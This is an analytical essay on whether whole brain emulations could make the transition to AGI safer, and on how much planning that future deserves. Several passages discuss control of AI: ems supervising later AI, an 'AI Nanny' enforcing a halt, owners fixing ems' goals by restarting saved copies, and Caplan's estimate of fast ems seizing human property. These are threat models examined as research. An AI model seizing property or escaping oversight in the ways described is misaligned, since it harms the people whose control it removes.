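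Many people who thought about AI risk before the deep learning boom favoured ems as a safer first step. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority of participants believed that emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. The participants were self-selected, but the abstract gives three reasons for their view.

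Emulations would be psychologically familiar, so people could use existing knowledge of human behaviour to choose whom to scan, and could design institutions for emulations in advance. By contrast, nobody knows beforehand how an entirely new kind of mind will behave.

Numbers and speed would help too, since many fast copies would find it easier to watch over the less humanlike AI that came later.

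The third reason is that fast researchers have more time to think for each unit of computing power available for experiments. If computers become ten times as fast, ems can also think ten times as fast, so the computers seem no faster to them. Ems would therefore have less opportunity to build AI by brute force and more reason to understand it first.

In her talk, Salamon also explained how ems could help a project that was ahead of its rivals. Her example was the atomic bomb, on which she said the United States had a four-year lead. In four years, ems running a thousand times as fast as people could do 4,000 years of research on making AI safe. At five times human speed, which is the memo's estimate of the limit on current hardware, they could do 20 years of research. That would still be useful, but not clearly more useful than hiring more biological researchers.

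*First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes using ems in an "AI Nanny", AI researcher Ben Goertzel's idea for a system that prevents anyone from building dangerous AI. Because a superintelligent nanny would itself be hard to control, the paper suggests an imperfect one with abilities closer to a human's, which might combine ems, enhanced humans and specialised AI. The idea fits a halt well because a halt needs enforcement, but it leaves open who would enforce the halt until the first em was ready.

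### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom is more cautious about the same benefits in his book. *Superintelligence 27*, from the online reading group on the book, summarises three supposed advantages of emulations over AI and his doubts about each.

People understand how human minds perform but know much less about how a modified em would behave, and engineers could design an AI to be understandable. An accurate em would inherit human values, but an em could work well enough to earn money without being accurate enough to keep those values. Humans are also often unkind, so human nature may not be a good template. The transition might be slower with ems and therefore easier to control, but that would also give rivals time to catch up, making power more likely to end up divided among competitors, which Bostrom considers dangerous. According to the summary, copying a brain could also cause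 an unusually abrupt jump, so the transition might not be slower.

Bostrom's largest concern is that ems would add a danger without removing the one from AI. If the ems went on to build superintelligent AI, humanity would have to survive two transitions:

total risk = 1 − (1 − risk from ems) × (1 − risk from later AI)

For example, suppose that going directly to AI carries a 30 percent risk of disaster and that the transition to ems carries a 10 percent risk. Developing ems first reduces the total risk only if it brings the later risk from AI below about 22 percent. It might, because AI would be less of a shock to a world already full of fast digital minds, and ems would be closer than humans in ability to the AI they had to control. The group that developed ems first might also be far enough ahead to work on AI without much interference. Bostrom thought emulation probably lowered the risk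 of the first transition, but he was unsure about the total risk from both.

His conclusion therefore depends on what else one believes. Promoting emulation looks better to someone who doubts that humans can learn to control AI unaided and who worries less about rival powers or neuromorphic AI. It also looks better if ems and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, since a small push could then change the order. Such close timing was easier to believe in 2014 than it is now, though a long enough halt to AI could make it plausible again.

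People alive today have another reason to want ems sooner. Many of them will die within decades, and advanced technology might save them. If their interests count for much more than those of future generations, faster progress is worth some extra risk.

### Distorted minds and obedient copies

The strategic case depends on the first ems being sound copies of well-chosen people. Bostrom expected cruder, distorted minds to come before sound copies. Shulman wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to humanity. A company racing to sell ems might accept emulations without these traits, since a distorted mind could still be good at its job.

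*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* explains how even a careful project to copy a trusted person could end up with an unfamiliar AI that resembles that person. Researchers who cannot measure some part of the brain may fill the gap with machine learning, training a substitute until the whole model performs well. But finding a component that works is much easier than finding one that works as the human version does. The resulting model might act like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually drift away from human behavior as its inhuman learning rules took effect.

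Leaving out the slow learning rules would avoid that drift, but the emulation could not form new ideas or lasting memories. The author thinks a mind that stayed accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as existing language models.

Accurate ems would be dangerous in a different way, because their owners could control them completely. Salamon points out that someone could save an em at a moment of peak productivity and restart it from there whenever its mood changed. A government could use the same method to keep an em's goals fixed. She describes an organisation that repeatedly tests copies in carefully defined roles until their behaviour is predictable, and compares it to the Panopticon, a prison design in which a guard could watch every inmate. Such ems would make excellent supervisors of AI, but also excellent soldiers and secret police. Salamon allows that moral objections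 might prevent such a system.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that when many copies of one person work together, competition would favour groups whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, as worker bees do for the hive. A copy might accept deletion at the end of a task because the others would live on. Such groups would coordinate far better than ordinary organisations, which might help to solve global problems such as enforcing a treaty, but might also allow one group to override everyone else's values. Whether ems made a halt safer could therefore depend heavily on who controlled the first ones.

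### Brain research that speeds up AI

Another objection is that, long before the first em exists, scanning and modelling brains could help engineers build neuromorphic AI. Eth notes that Bostrom ranked this kind of AI as less safe than either emulation or AI designed from first principles. An article in The Conversation compared borrowing from the brain to copying a classmate's exam answers, since the copier can get the right result without understanding it. Neuromorphic AI also wouldn't start with a particular person's values, which is the main attraction of an em.

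*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a true human emulation would be welcome, but that the research does harm until it is almost finished. Solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would give AI developers powerful ideas from the brain without producing an emulation. Because some parts of the brain are much harder to measure than others, a project is far more likely to end up in that range than to go straight to a full emulation. The essay accepts that secrecy might help in principle, but argues that such a large project would probably leak its methods. It also mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

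The memo reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the size of this effect. Its appendix lists twenty major innovations in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two, the idea of a neural network and a type of network used for images. It estimates that neuroscience now contributes about 3 percent of AI progress. Spending $100 million on emulation would increase relevant neuroscience by about 7 percent of a year's budget:

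3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

AI would arrive about one day sooner. The high estimate is four days.

Critics can reply that brain research has not yet progressed far enough to offer AI developers much, so its past influence is poor evidence about a project that came close to a working em. The memo does allow for a sudden discovery, with a 20 percent chance per decade of an insight that brings AI forward by five years, which would raise neuroscience's share to 10 percent. But it still divides the credit evenly among all relevant research, and a project aimed directly at reproducing human intelligence might be much more likely than the average laboratory to make such a discovery. The one-day estimate is therefore probably too low for a project with a real chance of success, and about right for one that would fail early.

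The effect also depends on which part of the research is funded. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one commenter agrees that a project aimed at emulation would probably do harm, but defends mapping the wiring of whole brains. In this commenter's view, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and small studies have already revealed most of what a map would show about it. The innate drives behind loneliness or compassion come from a few thousand groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain, each of which works differently. Laboratories carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. A map could help researchers choose which groups to study first, and the results might help engineers give AI better motives without making it more capable.

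The essay's author does not know whether mapping alone would help AI developers. The commenter also works on designing an AI's rewards, which the author considers probably safe but unlikely to succeed, because it avoids necessary problems such as keeping an intelligent system's goals stable as it changes itself. The author would rather delay AI as long as possible, and suggests using treaties, professional norms and social stigma. The commenter thinks a long delay is very unlikely and wants to use the remaining time to prepare for AI. Someone who expects a strict and lasting halt can worry less about brain research helping AI, because developers would not be free to use the findings.

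### What early spending could achieve

The memo also tries to estimate the value of emulation research done before AGI. The estimate assumes that a halt begins once advanced AI exists, that building an em then takes T months, and that the earlier research makes the em ready D months sooner.

Those D months change the outcome only if the halt collapses between the earlier date and the later one. If the halt is stable, the em arrives in time anyway. If the halt is very fragile, it collapses before either date. Suppose that the halt faces the same risk of collapse, h, every month. The chance that it survives for T months is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718, and the chance that the D months make the difference is approximately

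h × D × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, meaning that the average halt lasts exactly as long as the em takes to build. The maximum is then

D / (e × T)

The memo estimates that $100 million would save about 0.3 months and that an em would take 12 months to build, so the most the money could add is

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

Other lengths of halt give a lower figure.

| Average length of halt | Added chance that the em arrives in time |
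|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 0.7% |
| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 2 years | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

Since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, the author uses 0.3 percent. The next step is to multiply this by a 10 percent chance that ems would be useful in principle and a 10 percent chance that world politics would permit a halt if they were. Finally, the author assumes that, in such a world, getting ems before the halt collapsed would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by ten percentage points:

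0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10 points = 0.0003 points

For $100 million, that is a reduction of three in a million. Larger investments achieve less per dollar because a small field can't absorb money quickly. The author estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months and $1 billion would save 0.5, so a hundred times as much money buys little more than three times the benefit. By these figures, a $10 million project might be worth funding, but a $1 billion project would be far from worth it.

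Together, the two 10 percent guesses lower the result a hundredfold, and neither comes from data. Someone who found Salamon's arguments convincing might put the first at 50 percent, which would make the investment five times as valuable. Raising both to 30 percent would make it nine times as valuable. The ten-point reduction in risk is also a guess, and the author calls it generous.

The figure of 0.3 months comes from a separate set of guesses. If AGI is ten years away, the author expects the whole field to spend about $600 million by then and to shorten the later work by only two months. An extra $100 million would be about 15 percent of the spending, so it would save about 0.3 months. If AGI is 20 years away, the author expects the field to save three months, but $100 million would be only 3 percent of the spending and would save 0.1 months. The savings are small because the author expects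 most of the field's research to be superseded. The slowest step is finding the rules by which neurons change, and the author thinks people can't make much progress on it until AI is close to human level.

This assumption fits some halts better than others. An em takes 12 months only if a superintelligent AI, or something close to it, is available to help. Governments that feared such an AI would presumably want to stop before it existed, and people would then have to build the em with weaker tools. Suppose that this takes 20 years and that $100 million of early research saves one of them. The maximum becomes

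12 / (2.718 × 240) ≈ 1.8%

That is twice the memo's maximum, but it requires a halt averaging 20 years. If the average is five years, the figure falls to about 0.4 percent, close to the author's figure. Early research becomes much more valuable only if it cuts much of the total building time and the halt lasts long enough for someone to finish the emulation.

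## How much planning an unlikely future deserves

Most forecasters expect brain emulation to arrive after other human-level AI, but planners still have to decide how much time to give the chance that it arrives first. Hanson told Horgan that every scenario with at least a one percent chance should get one book in a hundred, which in effect makes attention proportional to probability. By that rule, the 3 percent chance that Metaculus users gave to emulation coming first would justify three books in a hundred. Hanson also wanted betting markets to estimate when different technologies are likely to arrive, which would stop authors from setting the odds for their own favourites.

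Even Hanson's critics tend to agree that the future deserves more study. The political scientist Paul Musgrave points out that universities have departments of history but none of the future, although businesses and governments pay for forecasts. He thinks the right amount of effort is well above zero (Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*). Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, an economist who strongly dislikes *The Age of Em*, wrote on Econlib (2016) that futurism deserves "vastly more intellectual attention".

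### One percent of what?

How many books a scenario deserves depends on how broadly it is defined. Suppose ems have a 3 percent chance of coming first. If an author splits that scenario into six equally likely versions, each has a half-percent chance and none deserves a book. If the author instead merges it with every other future in which machines do most of the work, the combined scenario deserves most of the books.

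Hanson puts the chance of the exact future he describes at "much less than one in a thousand". His book therefore passes his own test only as a guide to a family of similar futures. For planning, it makes sense to group futures that call for the same preparations. Planners would then ignore how em cities cool their computers, but separate futures by whether employers may copy a worker without her consent.

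Probability also doesn't measure the stakes or how much difference planning could make. By probability alone, two scenarios with a one percent chance would each get one book, even if one would disrupt a single industry and the other would end wages for almost everyone. Sarma and colleagues note in their RAND study that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help officials judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a different policy would change the predicted dates.

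The first book on a subject also usually adds more than the tenth. Hanson says almost nobody else had carefully analysed the social consequences of ems, which was a good reason to write *The Age of Em*. A second book would add most if it covered what the first one neglected. Caplan estimates that only about 2 percent of *The Age of Em* is about biological humans. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that very little happens to them during the em era. A government of biological humans would still want to know more about how its people would live.

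### A standard without numbers

Sarma and colleagues want planners to focus on AI scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially where preparation is poor. They compare these scenarios to a Taiwan crisis or an attack like the one on 11 September 2001, which they think need thorough plans even if they seem unlikely.

This standard takes account of stakes and neglect, which Hanson's rule leaves out. But it sets no threshold for "plausible", so a scenario can make the list without any indication of how much time it deserves. Sarma and colleagues recognise that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe, and that money spent this way can't go to present problems. They recommend starting with measures that would help in many futures, such as training officials to evaluate new AI systems.

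Emulation would clearly be consequential, and it is at least plausible. It is less clear that it needs its own preparation, because a plan for mass unemployment would help whether ems or conventional AI took the jobs. But legislators would face some problems specific to ems, such as who may copy a person, whether an em can refuse work, and whether deleting one is a crime. Sandberg (2014) argues in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that even people who doubt emulation is feasible should watch for signs of it, because adapting to it could take decades of early, worldwide effort.

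Sarma and colleagues discuss emulation briefly in an appendix and give several reasons to keep considering it. They say that it faces different technical obstacles from deep learning and that its milestones, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed, are easier to measure than general intelligence. They also mention a 2023 Foresight Institute workshop as a sign of renewed interest.

The best of these reasons is that emulation faces different obstacles from deep learning, so it could still arrive if deep learning failed. But the study does not develop that future. It lists possible causes of a long stagnation in AI, including a technical plateau and new regulation, and then mostly assumes that progress continues. Emulation takes little effort to monitor because its milestones are measurable, but they don't help much in judging how hard it will be to find the rules by which neurons change,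 which is the biggest uncertainty.

The appendix also gives emulation a 50 percent chance by 2064 and attributes this estimate to the 2008 Roadmap. The estimate comes from Sandberg's 2014 model, and the 50 percent figure applies only if emulation arrives at some point. In a fifth of the model's runs, computers never became powerful enough, so the model's overall chance by 2064 is about 40 percent. That lower figure still depends on the assumption that brains can be emulated in principle, and Sandberg says the model's inputs were largely his own guesses.

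Language models wrote most of the RAND study's text. Its human authors found that the drafts sometimes cited the wrong source, so each checked every reference, but they missed this mistake. It does not affect their standard for choosing scenarios, but it makes emulation look more likely than Sandberg's model does.

### Whether the details are reliable enough

Planners usually write several short scenarios that cover a range of possibilities. Hanson wrote one in great detail. When established theories made one answer clearly the most likely, he chose it, and otherwise he tended to choose whichever was easiest to analyse.

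Anders Sandberg likes this approach in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, partly because concrete detail makes a possible future feel urgent. But he mentions the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of finding a story more believable as it gains details, even though each detail makes it less likely. If a scenario has 30 independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all are right is about one in 800. Planners rarely need every detail to be right, though. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest changes to Hanson's assumptions that would radically alter the outcome. This would show planners which details matter.

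The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander is more doubtful that anyone can predict a society in such detail. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he checks one of Hanson's examples of successful forecasting, 28 predictions that the engineer John Watkins made in 1900 about life a century later. Alexander judges only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures around the world, but he also expected strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q. Alexander thinks Watkins dropped those letters because he assumed people would abandon anything inefficient. He thinks Hanson makes a similar assumption when he expects competition to push ems towards the best institutions.

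Hanson expects his book to be a useful guide to at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold. Alexander put Watkins's score at 29 percent. Planners can use such a guide to find questions they would otherwise miss, but they cannot tell in advance which of its answers to trust.

Caplan checked five random pages to measure the book's accuracy, and concluded on Econlib that it was about 80 percent wrong. Hanson rescored the results in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four of the 23 passages, mostly because he thought Caplan had misread them or had not really judged them, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 percent. Half of those disagreements came from Caplan's belief that ems would be "robot-like", and leaving them out lowered the figure to about 31 percent. Nobody can yet check the predictions, so these scores measure how far two economists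 agree, but they show how much the book's assessment depends on what ems would want.

Caplan expects employers to copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. As Hanson reports in *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan argues that most people, and therefore the law, would not regard ems as human, and that humans would control which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke. Alexander expects a similar result from editing the ems. Employers could give ems the mental effects of stimulants without the bodily side effects, or control the parts of the ems' brains that produce pleasure, until the ems thought about nothing but work.

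Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that many apparently wasteful habits make people productive. He argued that workers do better with breaks, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help people maintain relationships. He also told Caplan that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. Caplan had cited no studies showing that robot-like workers perform best, and Hanson asked for some.

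Hanson has the better evidence about people as they are now, but no employer today can edit a worker's brain, test the change on a thousand copies and keep the best one. His picture of em life is therefore most reliable for the first ems and becomes less reliable as employers have more time to modify them.

### What applies to conventional AI as well

By the time Hanson spoke about his book again in 2026, it was most likely to be useful in futures where ems do not come first. In 2016 he had estimated that it would usefully inform at least 10 percent of future situations overall, as well as at least 30 percent if his assumptions held. Let p be the chance that the assumptions hold, and u the share of situations in which the book is useful if they fail. Treating his minimums as exact figures gives

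10% = 30% × p + u × (1 − p)

If the book were useless whenever its assumptions failed, p, the chance that they hold, would have to be 33 percent, far above the forecasts for emulation coming first. If p is 3 percent, then u, the book's usefulness when its assumptions fail, has to be about 9.4 percent, and roughly nine-tenths of its expected usefulness comes from futures that break those assumptions. The book can be that useful in those futures only if many of its conclusions depend on minds being cheap to copy rather than on their being copied from brains.

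| Hanson's conclusion about ems | What it depends on | Does it apply to conventional AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall towards the cost of hardware | Cheap copies | Yes, for jobs that AI can do cheaply |
| The number of workers grows as fast as the supply of computers | Cheap copies | Yes |
| The economy doubles every month or so | Cheap workers and machines that build machines | Yes, with the same doubts |
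| Workers need rest, friends and leisure | Human motives | No |
| Copies of one person form clans | Human identity | No |
| A few hundred people are the originals of most workers | Skills that only certain people have | No |

The argument about wages applies to any worker that people can copy. If a program can do an hour of an accountant's work for $2, competition pushes the price of that work towards $2, whether the program is an em or a language model. An em might refuse to work for too little, but a language model has no minimum price unless its owner sets one. But the copies have to be cheap. An em that costs $40,000 an hour to run would not lower an accountant's pay.

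Hanson expects productive firms to displace weaker ones quickly because they can copy whole teams, and Caplan accepted this prediction in his audit. A company that runs teams of AI agents could do the same.

The case for very fast growth rests partly on manufacturing. Hanson cites a 3D printer that could print about half of its own components in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long to make, or in about five weeks if that half took ten times as long. These estimates don't depend on who operates the printer. Sandberg similarly expects growth to rise sharply once people can turn capital almost directly into labour, whether as ems or as AI.

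Caplan sees almost no chance of the economy doubling every month. In his first review on Econlib, he argues that planning laws, scarce resources and any task that ems do badly would slow growth, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. Hanson answers that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry began, and that obstacles delayed those changes but didn't prevent them. His reply is a good reason not to rule out very fast growth, but two earlier accelerations are too few to establish that the economy would double every month.

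For a government, this is the most important disagreement about the scenario. If Caplan's upper guess is right, the economy would double in seven or eight years instead of 15, and a government would have time to notice and respond. If Hanson is right, unemployment support would have to be ready beforehand. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that support must be ready in advance for conventional AI, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration.

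Conclusions about brain emulation that depend on human nature do not transfer to language models. A talented person could bargain over terms before agreeing to be scanned, but a language model learns from the writing of millions of people, none of whom has much bargaining power, so the question becomes who owns the model.

Human safety would also be a different problem. Hanson hopes that ems would respect human property because they would share a legal system and have social ties with humans. Caplan replies that ems live so fast that even a small risk adds up. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in a year, the risk for that year would be

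1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope". With conventional AI, people could not count on inherited human loyalties at all.

Caplan also says that Hanson exaggerates the difference between a future with ems and one with other AI. If employers made ems docile, as Caplan and Alexander expect, most plans for conventional AI would work for ems too. Ems would need much separate planning only if Hanson is right that they would remain recognisably human.

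### Dividing a hundred analysts

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how probability, stakes, influence and neglect combine. A foundation wants to hire 100 analysts to plan for the future of AI. It scores the stakes of each future out of 100 and estimates its influence, meaning the share of those stakes that good planning could protect. It then calculates

weight = probability × stakes × influence

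| Future | Probability | Stakes | Influence | Weight | Analysts already working on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional AI comes first | 90% | 100 | 10% | 9.00 | 900 |
| AI stalls for decades and no ems arrive | 7% | 40 | 20% | 0.56 | 40 |
| Ems come first | 3% | 100 | 10% | 0.30 | 10 |

Ems that arrive after conventional AI belong to the first row.

To account for neglect, suppose that each extra analyst adds less than the one before, so that

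value of one more analyst = weight / number already working

For conventional AI this is 9 / 900 = 0.010, for a stall it is 0.56 / 40 = 0.014, and for ems it is 0.30 / 10 = 0.030. The first new analyst should therefore work on ems, even though they are the least likely to come first. But this advantage shrinks with each analyst added to ems. The foundation does best when one more analyst would be worth the same in all three areas, which happens when 58 of the new analysts work on conventional AI, 20 on a stall and 22 on ems. Then 32 of the 1,050 people planning, or 3 percent, would work on ems.

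When returns diminish in this way, the ideal number of people in each area is proportional to its weight. If stakes and influence were the same for every future, the numbers would be proportional to probability, which is Hanson's rule. So the rule is a reasonable starting point for people who cannot say which futures matter more or which they could influence.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If plans for conventional AI already covered half of what ems would require, extra work on ems would have half the influence, and only six of the new analysts should do it. If the chance that ems come first were 1 percent instead of 3, with the difference going to conventional AI, the foundation should add only one analyst to the ten already there.

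Even 32 analysts would cost only a few million dollars a year. Building ems would cost much more, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* found that it would do little to reduce the risks from AI. Planning for a future with ems can therefore be worth funding even if a scanning programme is not.

### Events that should change the numbers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans, but warn against treating these events as "trip wires" that set off a particular response. Policy hardly changed when AI passed professional examinations and other tests that once seemed remarkable, partly because people disagreed about what each result meant. It is more realistic to recalculate the weights when such events occur.

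In brain research, the most informative event would be a worm model that learns, especially if it also remembered what the original worm had been taught. This would show that researchers could capture both a memory and the rules for forming new ones. Neuroscience was the last requirement to be met in 35 percent of the runs of Sandberg's 2014 model. Ems could arrive with little warning in those cases, so an early sign would be especially valuable. If no worm model can learn by 2045, the median date neuroscientists gave for a worm emulation, planners should give ems less attention.

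A complete mouse connectome would probably get more publicity but should change the numbers less, because scanning was the last requirement in only 8 percent of the runs. Its cost would matter more than its completion date. Schons thinks a mouse map could cost about $100 million. If it cost several billion, a human scan would be further off than he expects. Zanichelli and colleagues published a cost calculator and data that can help planners update such estimates. If the map raised the chance that ems come first from 3 to 4 percent, at the expense of conventional AI, the ideal number of people planning for ems in the example would rise from 32 to about 43.

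A lasting halt to AI would have a much larger effect. An announcement alone should not change much, since governments could abandon it within a year. Planners should check whether inspectors can detect violations, whether the main AI powers still comply after a change of government, and whether the rules let emulation projects use large numbers of chips.

A long plateau in AI progress would similarly strengthen the case for emulation if developers kept adding computing power and researchers for several years and their models still failed at the same kinds of work. A slowdown caused by a chip shortage would strengthen it much less, because emulations need chips too. In 56 percent of Sandberg's runs, computing power was the last requirement to be met.

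Suppose a halt or plateau looked durable enough that the chance of conventional AI coming first fell to 50 percent, leaving a 35 percent chance of a stall without ems and a 15 percent chance of ems coming first. The ideal number of people planning for ems would then be about 170 out of 1,050, more than five times as many as before.

Further progress in AI should move the numbers the other way. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners stop assuming a long wait for AGI if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Models can already complete some very large software projects when the results are easy to check. If AI also took over most AI research, ems could probably come first only if governments abruptly stopped AI development. People planning for ems should then spend most of their time on what would happen if ems arrived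 after AGI.
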